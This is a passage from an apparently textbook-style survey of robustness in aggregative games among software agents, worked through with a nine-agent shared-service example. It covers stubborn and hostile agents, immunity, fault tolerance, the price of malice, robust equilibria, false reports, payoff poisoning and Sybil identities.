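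The noise also hides less than the mediator does. Wang and Nedić compare two games in which one agent has different payoff functions, and guarantee that an observer who reads every message can barely tell the games apart. But the two functions must lead to the same behaviour near the equilibrium. For example, the guarantee covers whether agent 1 faces a surcharge on requests above 30, because the agent sends about 10 either way. It doesn't cover whether agent 1 values each request at 100 − X or 110 − X, since this changes its equilibrium action from 10 to 19. The mediator's guarantee covers both. The noise also leaves a gap when an agent has only one neighbour, because their updates can be correlated and the neighbour may be able to infer something from its own updates.

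## What happens when some agents are faulty or hostile

Every adjustment rule described so far relies on agents that keep moving towards their best responses. Suppose that one of the nine agents in the shared service instead sends a constant 55 requests a minute. The load on the service is the same whether the agent has a bug or its owner wants to crowd out the others.

### One stubborn agent among nine

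Let s be the number of requests from the stubborn agent, and let each of the eight honest agents send x. An honest agent then faces s + 7x requests from the others, so its best response is x = (100 − s − 7x)/2. Solving for x gives

x = (100 − s)/9 and X = s + 8x = (800 + s)/9.

Each unit requested is worth 100 − X, which also equals (100 − s)/9. An honest agent therefore earns ((100 − s)/9)², and the stubborn agent earns s(100 − s)/9.

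| Stubborn agent's requests | Requests per honest agent | Total | Payoff per honest agent | Stubborn agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (equilibrium) | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 91.1 | 79 | 178 |
| 55 | 5 | 95 | 25 | 275 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The stubborn agent's 55 requests are 45 more than it sends at equilibrium, but the total rises by only 5 because the honest agents together send 40 fewer. The total load is therefore resilient, while the honest agents' payoffs fall. The stubborn agent benefits from the requests they give up. It earns 275, and the most it could earn with any fixed number of requests is 278, at 50 requests, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff has good reason to be stubborn if it can. An agent that wants only to do harm sends 100 requests and earns nothing.

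The table shows the service after the honest agents have adapted. In the first minute they still send 10 requests each, the total is 135, and each of them loses 350. If they all adjust at the same time, they need some damping to reach the figures in the table.

A cap of 20 requests per agent leaves the honest agents with at least 79 if one agent is hostile. With two hostile agents at the cap they earn 56 each, with three 33, with four 11, and with five nothing. (Whether an operator should impose such a cap is a question for a later section.)

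Adding honest agents does not dilute the harm from a stubborn one. If one of n agents stubbornly sends s requests, each honest agent earns ((100 − s)/n)². A stubborn agent that sends 55 requests cuts each honest agent's payoff by 75% when n is 9 and by about 80% when n is 999. A limit on requests that shrinks as the population grows does reduce the harm. If no agent can send more than 200/n requests, a hostile agent at the limit cuts each honest agent's payoff by 25% when n is 9, 2% when n is 99 and 0.2% when n is 999.

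### A stuck minority among agents that follow each other

With strategic complements, the other agents amplify a disturbance. Suppose each agent in a large population chooses how much to trust a new data source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An honest agent would choose 0 based on its own information alone, but it also wants to stay close to the population average m. Its payoff is −0.9(x − m)² − 0.1x², so its best choice is x = 0.9m. If every agent is honest, they all choose 0.

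Now let a share p of the agents be stuck at 1. The average is then p + (1 − p)x, and substituting this into x = 0.9m gives

x = 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

If 5% of the agents are stuck, the honest ones settle at about 0.31. The stuck agents alone raise the average from 0 to 0.05. The honest agents follow, which raises the average further, until it settles at about 0.34, seven times the initial increase. If one agent in nine is stuck, the other eight end up at 0.5. These results depend heavily on the weight of 0.9 on the average. If honest agents weighted the average and their own information equally, they would move only to 0.05 when 5% of agents are stuck.

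Here the aggregate shifts substantially, but the honest agents' payoffs barely change. Each honest agent loses about 0.011 and would lose ten times as much if it stayed at 0 while the others moved, so none has a reason to stay there alone. An operator who watched only payoffs would probably miss the problem, whereas in the shared service an operator would miss it by watching only the total.

### Immunity to faults and to coalitions

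In 2006 the computer scientists Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed equilibrium concepts that cover both faulty players and groups of players who cooperate. *Gamu Blue* (2024) writes them out in symbols. Let u<sub>i</sub>(s) be player i's payoff when everybody follows the joint strategy s. The strategy is t-immune if

u<sub>i</sub>(players in T do anything, the rest follow s) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(s)

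for every group T of at most t players and every player i outside it. In other words, up to t players can do whatever they like without making anybody else worse off.

The equilibrium of the shared service is not even 1-immune, since a single extra request from one agent lowers each other agent's payoff by 10. In any aggregative game, faulty players can affect an honest player's payoff only through the aggregate, so immunity depends on whether they can push the aggregate in the harmful direction. With a cap of exactly 10 requests per agent, everyone already sends the maximum, and a faulty agent can only send fewer, which helps the others. The equilibrium is then immune to any number of faulty agents.

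The kind of fault also matters. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) adds separate definitions for players that may crash. If an agent in the service crashes and sends nothing, each of the others earns 200 instead of 100, with or without a cap.

A strategy is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by changing their actions together. With k = 1, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The service's equilibrium is not 2-resilient. If two agents both cut their requests from 10 to 7.5, the total falls to 85 and each of the two earns 112.5. The seven outsiders gain even more, earning 150 each. But the definition holds the outsiders' actions fixed. If they respond by sending about 10.6 requests each, the two cooperating agents earn only about 80 each, less than before they cooperated.

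In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, whatever up to t faulty players do, and those faulty players can't harm the rest. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* adds that this must hold even if the faulty players join the coalition. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out that the t players need not be irrational, because the definition covers them whatever they want. It also argues for limiting k because large coalitions are hard to coordinate. That argument is weaker for software agents, since many copies of one program may act alike without negotiating.

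### Fault tolerance in large games

While immunity protects honest players' payoffs, fault tolerance, a concept from the economist Kfir Eliaz's 2002 work, preserves their incentive to follow the equilibrium. An equilibrium is t-fault-tolerant if each player's strategy remains a best response when up to t others do anything at all and the rest follow the equilibrium. It is (t, ε)-fault-tolerant if, under the same conditions, no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is 0-fault-tolerant, and an n-player equilibrium that tolerates n − 1 faults consists of dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do.

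Fault tolerance can hold approximately even when immunity fails badly. If a faulty agent in the service sends 2 requests too many, each honest agent loses 20, a fifth of its payoff. An honest agent that switches to its new best response of 9 requests recovers only 1, so it has almost no reason to change what it does. More generally, an excess of Δ requests lowers each honest agent's payoff by 10Δ, and an honest agent can gain at most Δ²/4 by adjusting, as long as Δ is at most 20.

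Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) showed in *Fault tolerance in large games* that many large games have this property without being designed for it. Their first result covers games where one player's action can change another's payoff by at most a small amount δ. Gradwohl and Kalai report that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is (t, ε)-fault-tolerant, with t proportional to the number of players n.

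The t faulty players can change an honest player's earnings by at most tδ, whether it keeps its current action or switches to another, so they can raise its gain from switching by at most 2tδ. In the earlier game where each agent chooses between a shared service and its own slower server, δ is 1/n and agents earn about 0.25. If a possible gain of 0.05 is acceptable, this bound guarantees tolerance of two faults among 99 agents and 24 among 999, but not of even one among nine.

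The argument also limits the loss in payoffs to tδ, so in these games approximate fault tolerance comes with approximate immunity. But both limits are absolute amounts, which can be large relative to what agents earn. In the service with fixed capacity and at most 200/n requests per agent, one agent can change another's payoff by up to 40,000/n². This is roughly four times an agent's equilibrium payoff, however large n is.

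The second result covers anonymous games, including those where payoffs change abruptly. Such a game has at least one equilibrium that tolerates a number of faults on the order of √n, where n is the number of players. This is weaker than the first result because the players might be in some other equilibrium, and because the tolerable share of faulty players shrinks as the population grows. If n grows ten-thousandfold, from 100 to a million, √n grows only a hundredfold.

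Much less is certain outside these classes. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) called it unclear whether general games have immune equilibria, even approximate ones, and whether these are hard to compute. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) tries to prove existence the way Nash did, by looking for a fixed point of the players' best responses. But each response must be best whatever the faulty players do, and often no such response exists. In the service, for example, an agent does best to send 10 requests if a possibly faulty agent sends 10, but only 5 if it sends 20.

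Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, use fault tolerance to compare equilibria. The critical mass of an equilibrium is the smallest number m such that whenever at least m players follow it, following it is a best response for each of them. Its resilience index is the number of players minus the critical mass, which is the largest number of defectors it can tolerate.

In one example, 100,000 citizens decide whether to rebel, and the government jails one randomly chosen rebel for a day. Universal rebellion and universal obedience are both Nash equilibria. But a single rebel undermines universal obedience, and two rebels are enough to make rebellion attractive to everyone, so universal rebellion has a critical mass of 2. If the government instead jails up to 100 rebels for a year each, the critical mass rises to 18,350.

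The index also distinguishes the two equilibria, full effort and zero effort, of the game in which nine agents corroborate each other's reports of attacks. An agent's best effort is a quarter of the others' total, up to a limit of 10. Full effort remains best as long as at least four other agents also put in 10, so its critical mass is 5 and its resilience index is 4. Zero effort has an index of 0, since one active agent is enough to make the others put in effort too. However, the index does not measure payoffs. If four agents stop reporting, full effort is still best for the remaining five, but each one's payoff falls from 150 to 50.

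### The price of malice

These definitions specify how many faults an equilibrium withstands, while the price of malice measures how much damage the faults do. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) builds it on the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the players could achieve by cooperating. The price of Byzantine anarchy, PoB(b), is the same ratio with b malicious players, counting only the honest players' costs. The price of malice is PoB(b)/PoB(0).

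In one model, each computer in a grid has an owner who either pays 1 for protection or risks losing L to a virus. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected computers connected to it. In a connected cluster of k unprotected computers, out of n in the grid, each owner has an expected loss of Lk/n. Owners therefore tolerate unprotected clusters of up to n/L computers. Malicious owners falsely claim that their computers are protected, and these computers join clusters that other owners believed were separate.

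With 10,000 computers and L = 100, one equilibrium has 100 columns of 100 computers each, with every second column protected. The total cost is 10,000, half for protection and half for expected infections. If nine consecutive protected columns each contain one malicious computer, and the honest owners don't know it, ten unprotected columns merge into one cluster of 1,009 computers. The honest owners' total cost then nearly doubles, to about 19,100.

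In general, with s honest owners and b below L/2 − 1, the price of malice in this case is on the order of 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL). It grows with the square of b because additional malicious computers merge clusters into a larger one, which raises both the number of victims and each victim's chance of infection. This game is not aggregative, because a computer's risk depends on its neighbours' protection and not on the total number of owners who have paid, so an operator who knew only that total could not have predicted the damage.

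If owners know how many computers are malicious and each assumes the worst placement for their own computer, more of them buy protection. Moscibroda and colleagues call the possible benefit the fear factor, defined as 1 divided by the price of malice. Their lower bound on the price of malice is about 0.04 for any number of malicious computers. The bound allows a large improvement but doesn't prove that one occurs.

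Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, objected that PoB(b) and PoB(0) may come from different worst-case instances, and that every owner acts as if all the malicious players were attacking it personally. They compare one game with itself. A continuous flow of traffic chooses routes through a network, and a malicious player takes control of a small share of that flow and uses it to delay the rest as much as possible. If D(α) is the honest traffic's average delay when the malicious share is α, the price of malice is

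(D(α) − D(0))/(α × D(0)) as α shrinks to zero.

A price of 3 means that each 1% of malicious traffic adds about 3% to the delay.

In this model the malicious player can redirect traffic but not add to it. If all traffic uses a single shared link, the player can do no harm, because the load is the same whoever controls it. The player can do harm only if routes use resources unequally. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing* (2009) describes a network with several parallel links and one extra route that runs through all of them. Suppose there are ten links, the delay on each equals its load, and 10 units of traffic are spread evenly, so that each link has a delay of 1. A malicious player who controls 1 of those units sends it along the extra route. The other 9 units put 0.9 on each link, the malicious unit adds 1 to every link, and the delay on each rises to 1.9.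 The price of malice is 9, and it would be higher with more links. Babaioff and colleagues left open how to bound the price for a general network in terms of features such as its number of links.

A congestion game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, but adding malicious players can remove it. Babaioff and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which only the malicious player randomises, and that nobody needs to randomise if delays are linear or rise ever more slowly with load. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) studies individual players who are each malicious with some probability. In this model, an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist even if delays are linear and each player uses only one resource.

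### When malice helps

The price of malice can be negative. Babaioff and colleagues call this the "windfall of malice" and illustrate it with a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can collaborate, defect or inspect. They leave the payoffs open, but the following ones work. Each player starts with 1. Collaborating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each other player's by 1.5. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and every defector's by 5.

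Three self-interested players all defect, and each earns 1. Nobody inspects, because inspecting only costs money. If the third player turns malicious, it inspects any defectors in order to hurt them. The other two now do better by collaborating, and each earns 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. Their combined payoff rises by half, from 2 to 3, because the malicious player carries out a punishment that self-interested players would not pay for.

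Gairing also finds congestion games in which the possibility of malicious players lowers the total cost in the worst equilibrium. This happens only when the threat discourages behaviour that was already harming everyone. In the shared service, honest agents send fewer requests when one agent is stubborn, but the total still rises because the stubborn agent adds more requests than the others cut.

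### Preparing for a range of aggregates

Agents could also plan for disturbances. In *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) propose an equilibrium in which each agent guards against a range of aggregates around the one that emerges. An agent can therefore prepare for a deviation without knowing whether it would come from errors, malice or newcomers.

The agent considers every probability distribution over possible aggregates that lies within a distance ε of the actual aggregate. This distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. Because the actual aggregate is a single value X, the distance is (E|X̂ − X|<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>, where X̂ is a random aggregate drawn from the distribution the agent considers, E denotes the expected value, and p is at least 1. With p = 1, it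 is the average distance from X.

In a strategically robust Wardrop equilibrium, each agent chooses an action that minimises its expected cost under the worst distribution in this set, which is centred on the aggregate that the agents' actions produce. As in an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium, agents ignore their own effect on the aggregate. The two concepts coincide when ε is zero. If ε is very large, each agent plays a security strategy, which minimises its worst-case cost over all possible aggregates.

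In the shared service, the worst case is a total that is ε higher than it appears. An agent with x requests therefore acts as if its payoff were x × (100 − X − ε), and the total settles at 100 − ε. When ε = 0, the total is 100 and all payoffs are zero. When ε = 50, the total is 50, which maximises the agents' joint payoff, and each of nine agents earns 278. More caution than this lowers payoffs.

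Feik and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for every ε under much the same conditions as the standard existence theorem described earlier. Each agent's cost must be convex in its own action with the aggregate held fixed, and the aggregate must change continuously with the agents' actions. The set of aggregates that agents consider possible must also be bounded, include its boundary and contain every aggregate that could occur. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, because the standard form of the variational inequality can't handle the kinks that a worst-case cost may have. To apply the theorem, it shows that each agent's set of robust best responses is convex and never empty, and that limits of best responses are themselves best responses. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) had already proved existence for a version based on Nash equilibria.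 Unlike the aggregative version, that one requires agents to know about each other's individual actions, and it takes more computation as the number of agents grows.

Computing the equilibrium looks hard because the feared set contains infinitely many distributions. Duality, a technique that turns a limit into a price, gets around this. Each agent chooses its action x together with a number λ, and its cost becomes

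(the largest value of J(x, X̂) − λ|X − X̂|<sup>p</sup> over all possible X̂) + λε<sup>p</sup>,

where J is the original cost. An imaginary opponent may choose any X̂ but pays λ for moving it away from X. In the service with p = 2, the opponent's best choice is X̂ = X + x/(2λ), the agent's best λ is x/(2ε), and the cost reduces to −x(100 − X − ε), as it should. An ordinary Wardrop equilibrium of this modified game gives a robust equilibrium of the original one.

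The inner maximisation can still be difficult, but if costs are concave in the aggregate and the set of possible aggregates is convex, it becomes a minimisation that standard software can solve. Agents then repeatedly minimise their modified costs, with a penalty for moving far from their last choice. If this process converges, it has found an equilibrium, but Feik and colleagues leave open whether it always converges. *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a related concept, but there the uncertainty concerns limits that the agents share, such as the capacity of a power grid, rather than the behaviour of other agents.

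Feik and colleagues tested their concept in a simulation of 100 identical electric cars. Each car needs 9 kWh and can charge at up to 2 kW between 5 p.m. and 10 a.m., and the price in each hour rises with demand. Without robustness, the cars concentrate their charging in the hours when other demand is low. With robustness set to ε = 4, they spread it almost evenly. When demand unexpectedly rose by 1, 2 or 4 kW for two hours at a random time, some robustness lowered both the average and the worst cost. In a second setting, with a constant price until 1 a.m. and a price proportional to charging from 2 a.m., ε = 1.2 brought the price of anarchy down to 1, so the cars minimised their total cost even with no disturbance. Feik and colleagues don't yet have a general explanation of when this happens.

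A two-hour surprise is easier to prepare for than an agent that never reduces its requests. The following table shows the concept applied to the shared service when one of the nine agents jumps to 55 requests and stays there, assuming that honest agents split their requests equally.

| ε | Honest payoff before the jump | Right after the jump | After honest agents adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −488 | 0 |
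| 10 | 100 | −350 | 44 |
| 30 | 233 | −134 | 56 |
| 50 | 278 | 3 | 0 |

With ε = 50, honest agents avoid a loss in the first minute, because the jump adds slightly less than 50 to the total. But the feared range is centred on the actual total, so it moves up with the stubborn agent's requests. Once the honest agents see a total of at least 55, they fear a total of at least 105 and stop sending requests. The stubborn agent then has the service to itself and earns 2,475, nine times as much as against agents that play ordinary best responses. A hostile agent that knows ε can calculate how many requests it takes to drive the others out.

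## Attacks through false reports, poisoned feedback and extra identities

The hostile agents in the previous section did their damage openly, through the requests they sent. An attacker can also corrupt the information that other agents use to work out their best responses, without attacking the service itself.

### What a false total does to the shared service

Suppose the eight honest agents learn the total from agent 1, which overstates it by 10. An honest agent's backward reply to a total of X is 100 − X requests, so each of them now sends 100 − (X + 10) = 90 − X. Agent 1 knows the true total and sends 100 − X. The nine actions add up to X only if

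8 × (90 − X) + (100 − X) = X,

which gives X = 82. Each honest agent sends 8 requests, the liar sends 18, and every request is worth 18. The liar's payoff rises from 100 to 18 × 18 = 324. Each honest agent's payoff also rises, from 100 to 8 × 18 = 144, because the service was overloaded and the lie makes the honest agents hold back. An operator who watches for falling payoffs would therefore notice nothing.

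| Error in the reported total | Requests per honest agent | Liar's requests | True total | Payoff per honest agent | Liar's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| +10 | 8 | 18 | 82 | 144 | 324 |
| +30 | 4 | 34 | 66 | 136 | 1,156 |
| +40 | 2 | 42 | 58 | 84 | 1,764 |
| +50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |

The honest agents gain from any overstatement below 37.5 and lose from larger ones. With an overstatement of 50, only the liar uses the service. An attacker that wants only to do harm understates the total instead. If it understates it by 12.5, the honest agents fill the service to capacity and every payoff drops to zero, even though the attacker sends no requests.

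If agents estimate the total by exchanging messages, one false estimate at the start is enough to mislead all of them. In the algorithm of Koshal and colleagues, nothing corrects a wrong starting value, because agents later add only the changes in their actions. If agent 1 sets its first estimate 10 too high and then follows the rules, the sum of the estimates will be 10 too high in every later round. Averaging spreads the error until all agents work with a total that is 10 too high.

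An honest agent can notice false information by comparing the payoff it receives with the one it expected. An agent that sends 8 requests and believes the total is 92 expects a payoff of 8 × 8 = 64, but it receives 144. Gadjov and Pavel (2021) point out in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting* that an agent in this position knows that some of its information is wrong, but usually not who supplied it. In the shared service, the agent can also work out the correct total without the report. It divides 144 by 8 to find that each request was worth 18, which means the total was 82.

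This works only if the agent knows its own payoff formula, receives its payoff promptly and without much noise, and is sending something. Once an overstatement of 50 has made the honest agents stop sending, their payoff is zero whatever the true total is, so they receive no evidence that the report is false.

### Discarding extreme reports

If payoffs don't reveal the truth, agents can filter what they hear. In Gadjov and Pavel's algorithm, each agent estimates every other agent's action separately. Some of these actions it can observe directly, as a drone can measure the position of another drone nearby. For the rest it relies on messages from its neighbours. Let D be the largest number of hostile neighbours that any honest agent has. An honest agent repeats these steps:

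1. It receives its neighbours' estimates of everybody's actions.
2. If it can observe an action directly, it uses the observation. Otherwise it discards the D highest reports above its own estimate and the D lowest reports below it (or all of them, if there are fewer than D on that side). It then takes a weighted average of the remaining reports and its own estimate.
3. It takes a gradient step as if these averages were correct, and sends its new estimates to its neighbours.

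For example, let D be 1. Agent 5 estimates that agent 1 sends 10 requests, and its neighbours report 9.8, 10.2, 10.4 and 30. Agent 5 drops 9.8 and 30 and averages the other two reports with its own estimate. If the liar reports 10.3 instead of 30, agent 5 keeps that report, but it falls between the honest reports of 10.2 and 10.4, so it has the same effect as giving those two reports slightly more weight. The proof relies on the fact that a hostile report is either dropped or equivalent to a mixture of honest ones.

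The filter requires each honest agent to have at least 2D + 1 neighbours. The nine agents in a ring have only two neighbours each, so they can't tolerate even one liar. Information about each action must also be able to reach every agent even if each one ignores 2D of its neighbours. Formally, if a group contains an agent and everyone who can observe it directly, but not the whole population, then someone outside the group must receive messages from at least 2D + 1 of its members. These conditions limit how many hostile neighbours an honest agent can have, but not the total number of hostile agents.

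The algorithm needs direct observations that cannot be tampered with. If agent 1 cannot observe agent 4 and receives conflicting reports about it from agents 2 and 3, it cannot tell from the messages which of them is lying. The same difficulty had arisen in earlier work on distributed optimisation, where agents jointly minimise the sum of their costs. A liar there looks like an honest agent with a different cost function, so filtering alone leads only to a compromise between the agents' individual optima.

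Gadjov and Pavel prove that, under these conditions and strong monotonicity, the agents converge to the true Nash equilibrium if the step size is small enough. In the shared service, every agent would end up at 10 requests and the liar would gain nothing.

The theorem also assumes that hostile agents lie about actions but still adjust their own actions towards higher payoffs. Gadjov and Pavel argue that this is reasonable, since an agent that lies for profit also wants to respond well to the others. They suggest that the assumption covers an agent with nothing at stake that only wants to disrupt the system, but the theorem doesn't apply to a game with such an agent. The agent's marginal payoff never changes, so the game can't be strongly monotone. The theorem doesn't cover the stubborn agent that sends 55 requests whatever happens, either.

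The filter also loses much of the advantage of an aggregative game, because each agent must track n separate actions instead of one total. Filtering estimates of the total would require less tracking, but the algorithm of Koshal and colleagues relies on those estimates adding up to the true total. Once agents ignore some messages, the weights that an agent receives no longer sum to 1, so the estimates may not add up correctly even if every agent is honest.

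Gadjov and Pavel illustrate the algorithm with 96 simulated robots, 12 of them hostile. Each robot tries to bring the group's average position to a target and to keep set distances from certain others. The hostile robots add random noise that averages zero to their messages. This is an easy test because such noise tends to cancel out over many messages, whereas an overstated total pushes all honest agents in the same direction.

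### Learning which neighbours to trust

In Guo and colleagues' method, agents judge the sender instead of the message, so the method needs no limit on the number of hostile neighbours. Each message comes with a trust value between 0 and 1, which the receiver might extract from physical features of a wireless signal. Any single value can be misleading, but the values average above 1/2 for honest neighbours and below 1/2 for hostile ones. An agent subtracts 1/2 from each value, keeps a running sum of the results for each neighbour, and ignores a neighbour's information while its sum is negative.

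If the average of a neighbour's trust values is E above or below 1/2, the probability of misjudging that neighbour after k observations is at most e<sup>−2E²k</sup>. This bound falls below 1% after 37 observations when E = 0.25 and after 231 when E = 0.1.

A liar's earlier reports still affect everybody's estimates after its neighbours begin to ignore it. So whenever an agent changes its mind about whether a neighbour is lying, it starts a countdown that spreads through the network. While the countdown runs, agents reset their actions and estimates to their starting values. After the last change of mind, the honest agents start again without the liars.

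Guo and colleagues prove that the agents then converge in expectation as they do without attackers, either exactly or approximately depending on the step size. The proof also requires that the trust values be independent and that every honest agent in the network can reach every other through honest agents alone.

They also claim that the time until all verdicts are correct depends only on the pair of neighbours with the least informative trust values, and not on the number of agents. This is doubtful, because their proof bounds the probability of error for one pair, and a larger network has more pairs for which the verdict could be wrong. Nine agents in a ring reach 18 verdicts about their neighbours. If each verdict independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 17%. If all nine hear from each other, there are 72 verdicts and the chance is 52%.

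A more practical problem is that the equilibrium includes only the honest agents' actions. If the eight honest agents in the shared service exclude the ninth, they settle at 11.1 requests each, which should give each a payoff of 123. But if the excluded agent still has access to the service and keeps sending 10 requests, each honest agent earns only 12. Ignoring an agent's messages therefore protects the others only if somebody also blocks its traffic or the honest agents account for it in their calculations.

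In a simulation, eight plug-in hybrid cars chose how much electricity to use at a price that rose with total demand, and two hostile players joined their network. One honest player changed its classification of a hostile neighbour five times before all classifications settled at iteration 20. Over 2,000 runs, the average remaining error was small.

The simulation drew the trust values at random from fixed distributions, so the hostile players could not influence them. A real attacker could build up trust before turning hostile. If a neighbour's trust values average 0.75 for 100 observations and then 0.25 after it turns hostile, the running sum takes about another 100 observations to fall below zero. Guo and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers to future work. Software agents communicating over the internet would also need a source of trust values other than the properties of a radio signal.

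### Poisoning what an agent learns from its payoffs

An agent that infers the total from its payoff no longer depends on reports, but the payoff figure must be correct. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of an attacker falsifying that figure for a single agent.

The agents in the model don't know their payoff functions. Each tries an action, sees the resulting payoff and learns from that alone. The attacker can't change any agent's action, but it knows the victim's payoff function and sees every agent's current action before it alters the payoff shown to the victim. Its budget is the sum of these alterations over time.

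A crude attacker would have to falsify the figures forever, at a cost proportional to the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues design an attack whose alterations fade as the agents learn. In the shared service, let r be the victim's best response to the others' current requests. Its true payoff from sending x requests is r² − (x − r)². To make the victim settle d requests below its best response, the attacker shows it

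r² − d² − (x − r + d)².

This false payoff is highest at x = r − d, where it equals the true payoff. At any other x, the attacker has to alter the figure by 2d times the distance between x and r − d. As the victim learns to send r − d requests, the alterations shrink towards zero.

With d = 5, the victim ends up sending 1 request and the other eight send 11 each. The total falls only from 90 to 89, but the victim's payoff falls from 100 to 11, while each of the others earns 121. Once the victim has settled on 1 request, it sees only true figures. If it tries a second request, its true payoff rises to 20, but the attacker shows it 10, so it goes back to 1. A victim that knew the total and its own payoff formula could detect the false figure, but only while it was trying a different number of requests.

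Yao and colleagues prove that the attack works against every learning method that converges at a polynomial rate in strongly monotone games, provided the victim's payoff meets a smoothness condition. The shift d must be small enough to keep the falsified game strongly monotone. Any shift meets this requirement in Cournot competition, but in contests the largest permitted shift shrinks as the number of players grows. If the agents' expected squared distance from equilibrium would normally fall in proportion to 1/t<sup>α</sup> after t rounds, the budget for T rounds grows at most in proportion to T<sup>1−2α/3</sup>. For the fastest known method, α is 1/4 and the exponent is 5/6, so a million times as many rounds reduces the bound on the average alteration per round to a tenth.

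The theorem guarantees only a small effect on the outcome. For the shared service with d = 5, it guarantees that the equilibrium actions move by a Euclidean distance of at least 0.5, but they actually move by 9.4. In Cournot competition, the guaranteed distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The actual distance in the shared service does not shrink this way, because in a large population the victim ends up sending nearly 2d fewer requests, provided it was sending that many before the attack.

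In experiments with 10, 50 and 100 Cournot firms, the attack changed the outcome less when there were more firms. One reason is that an attack that lowers the victim's output can't lower it by more than the victim would otherwise produce. With n firms, each firm's equilibrium output in these experiments is 180/(n + 1), which is 16.4 for 10 firms and 1.8 for 100.

An attacker that can poison every agent has far more control. Yao and colleagues show that such an attacker can move the equilibrium in any direction in Cournot competition. They note that a well-meaning planner might use the same technique to steer agents to a better outcome. In the shared service, applying d = 22.2 to all nine agents would lead each to send 5.6 requests, which maximises their joint payoff.

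### Slower learning as a defence

A falsified payoff does less damage if agents react less to each new payoff they receive. Yao and colleagues analyse this defence for MD-SCB, the fastest known learning method for their setting. Its learning rate, which controls how strongly an agent reacts, falls in proportion to 1/t<sup>φ</sup>. Without an attacker, convergence is fastest at φ = 1/2. At this value, MD-SCB still reaches the true equilibrium if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than T<sup>0.75</sup>. A larger φ lets it withstand any budget proportional to T<sup>ρ</sup> with ρ below 1, even if the attacker poisons many agents and doesn't follow the scheme above.

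| Convergence rate α without an attack | MD-SCB withstands budgets below | Budget sufficient against any method with this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | T<sup>0.75</sup> | T<sup>0.83</sup> |
| 0.15 | T<sup>0.85</sup> | T<sup>0.90</sup> |
| 0.05 | T<sup>0.95</sup> | T<sup>0.97</sup> |

The results prove a trade-off between speed and robustness when the speeds differ enough. A budget proportional to T<sup>0.9</sup> is enough to mislead every method with a rate of 0.15 or more, but not MD-SCB slowed to a rate of 0.05. In the experiments with 10 firms, the attack also needed a smaller budget against faster learning. The results don't show that every gain in speed reduces robustness, because what happens between the two budgets in each row is an open question.

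Without an attacker, MD-SCB needs 100 times as many rounds to reduce the squared distance from equilibrium tenfold. If the designer prepares for an attack budget proportional to T<sup>0.9</sup>, the factor needed to guarantee the same reduction rises to 10<sup>15</sup>. The designer must also estimate the attacker's budget in advance, because a learning rate that suits a small budget may fail against a larger one.

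### One principal with several agents

Gadjov and Pavel's filter tolerates a fixed number of hostile neighbours, and a cap limits how many requests each agent can send. Both protections weaken if one person or organisation can run as many agents as it likes. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

In the shared service, extra identities pay even if every agent reports truthfully and plays its best response. Suppose a principal runs k agents against eight agents that belong to others, and each agent maximises only its own payoff. There are now 8 + k agents, so each sends 100/(9 + k) requests at equilibrium, and each request is worth 100/(9 + k). The principal's agents together earn

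k × (100/(9 + k))² = 10,000k/(9 + k)².

| Agents run by the principal | Requests per agent | Total | Principal's payoff | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 165 | 83 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 91.7 | 208 | 69 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 94.4 | 278 | 31 |

The principal gains because each of its agents ignores the delay it causes the others. Two such agents together send 18.2 requests, and the other eight agents cut back in response. If the principal told its two agents to maximise their joint payoff, they would send a total of 10 requests and earn a total of 100, the same as a single agent.

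When a principal splits into nine agents, they send 50 requests in total and together earn 278. A single stubborn agent that always sends 50 earns the same amount, although none of the nine is stubborn. With more than nine agents the principal's payoff falls, and with 18 it is 247.

In general, a principal earns the most by running one more agent than all the other principals combined. If identities are free and every principal follows this rule, the number of agents grows without limit and payoffs approach zero. If nine principals run only two agents each, each principal earns 55 instead of 100.

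### What an identity check would have to establish

The total doesn't show whether a new agent belongs to an existing principal. It rises from 90 to 90.9 both when a principal adds a second agent and when an unrelated tenth agent joins. Publishing each agent's requests and payoff would not help, because those are also the same in both cases. Looking for signs of coordination would fail too, because the principal profits precisely when its agents act independently, and they never need to exchange a message.

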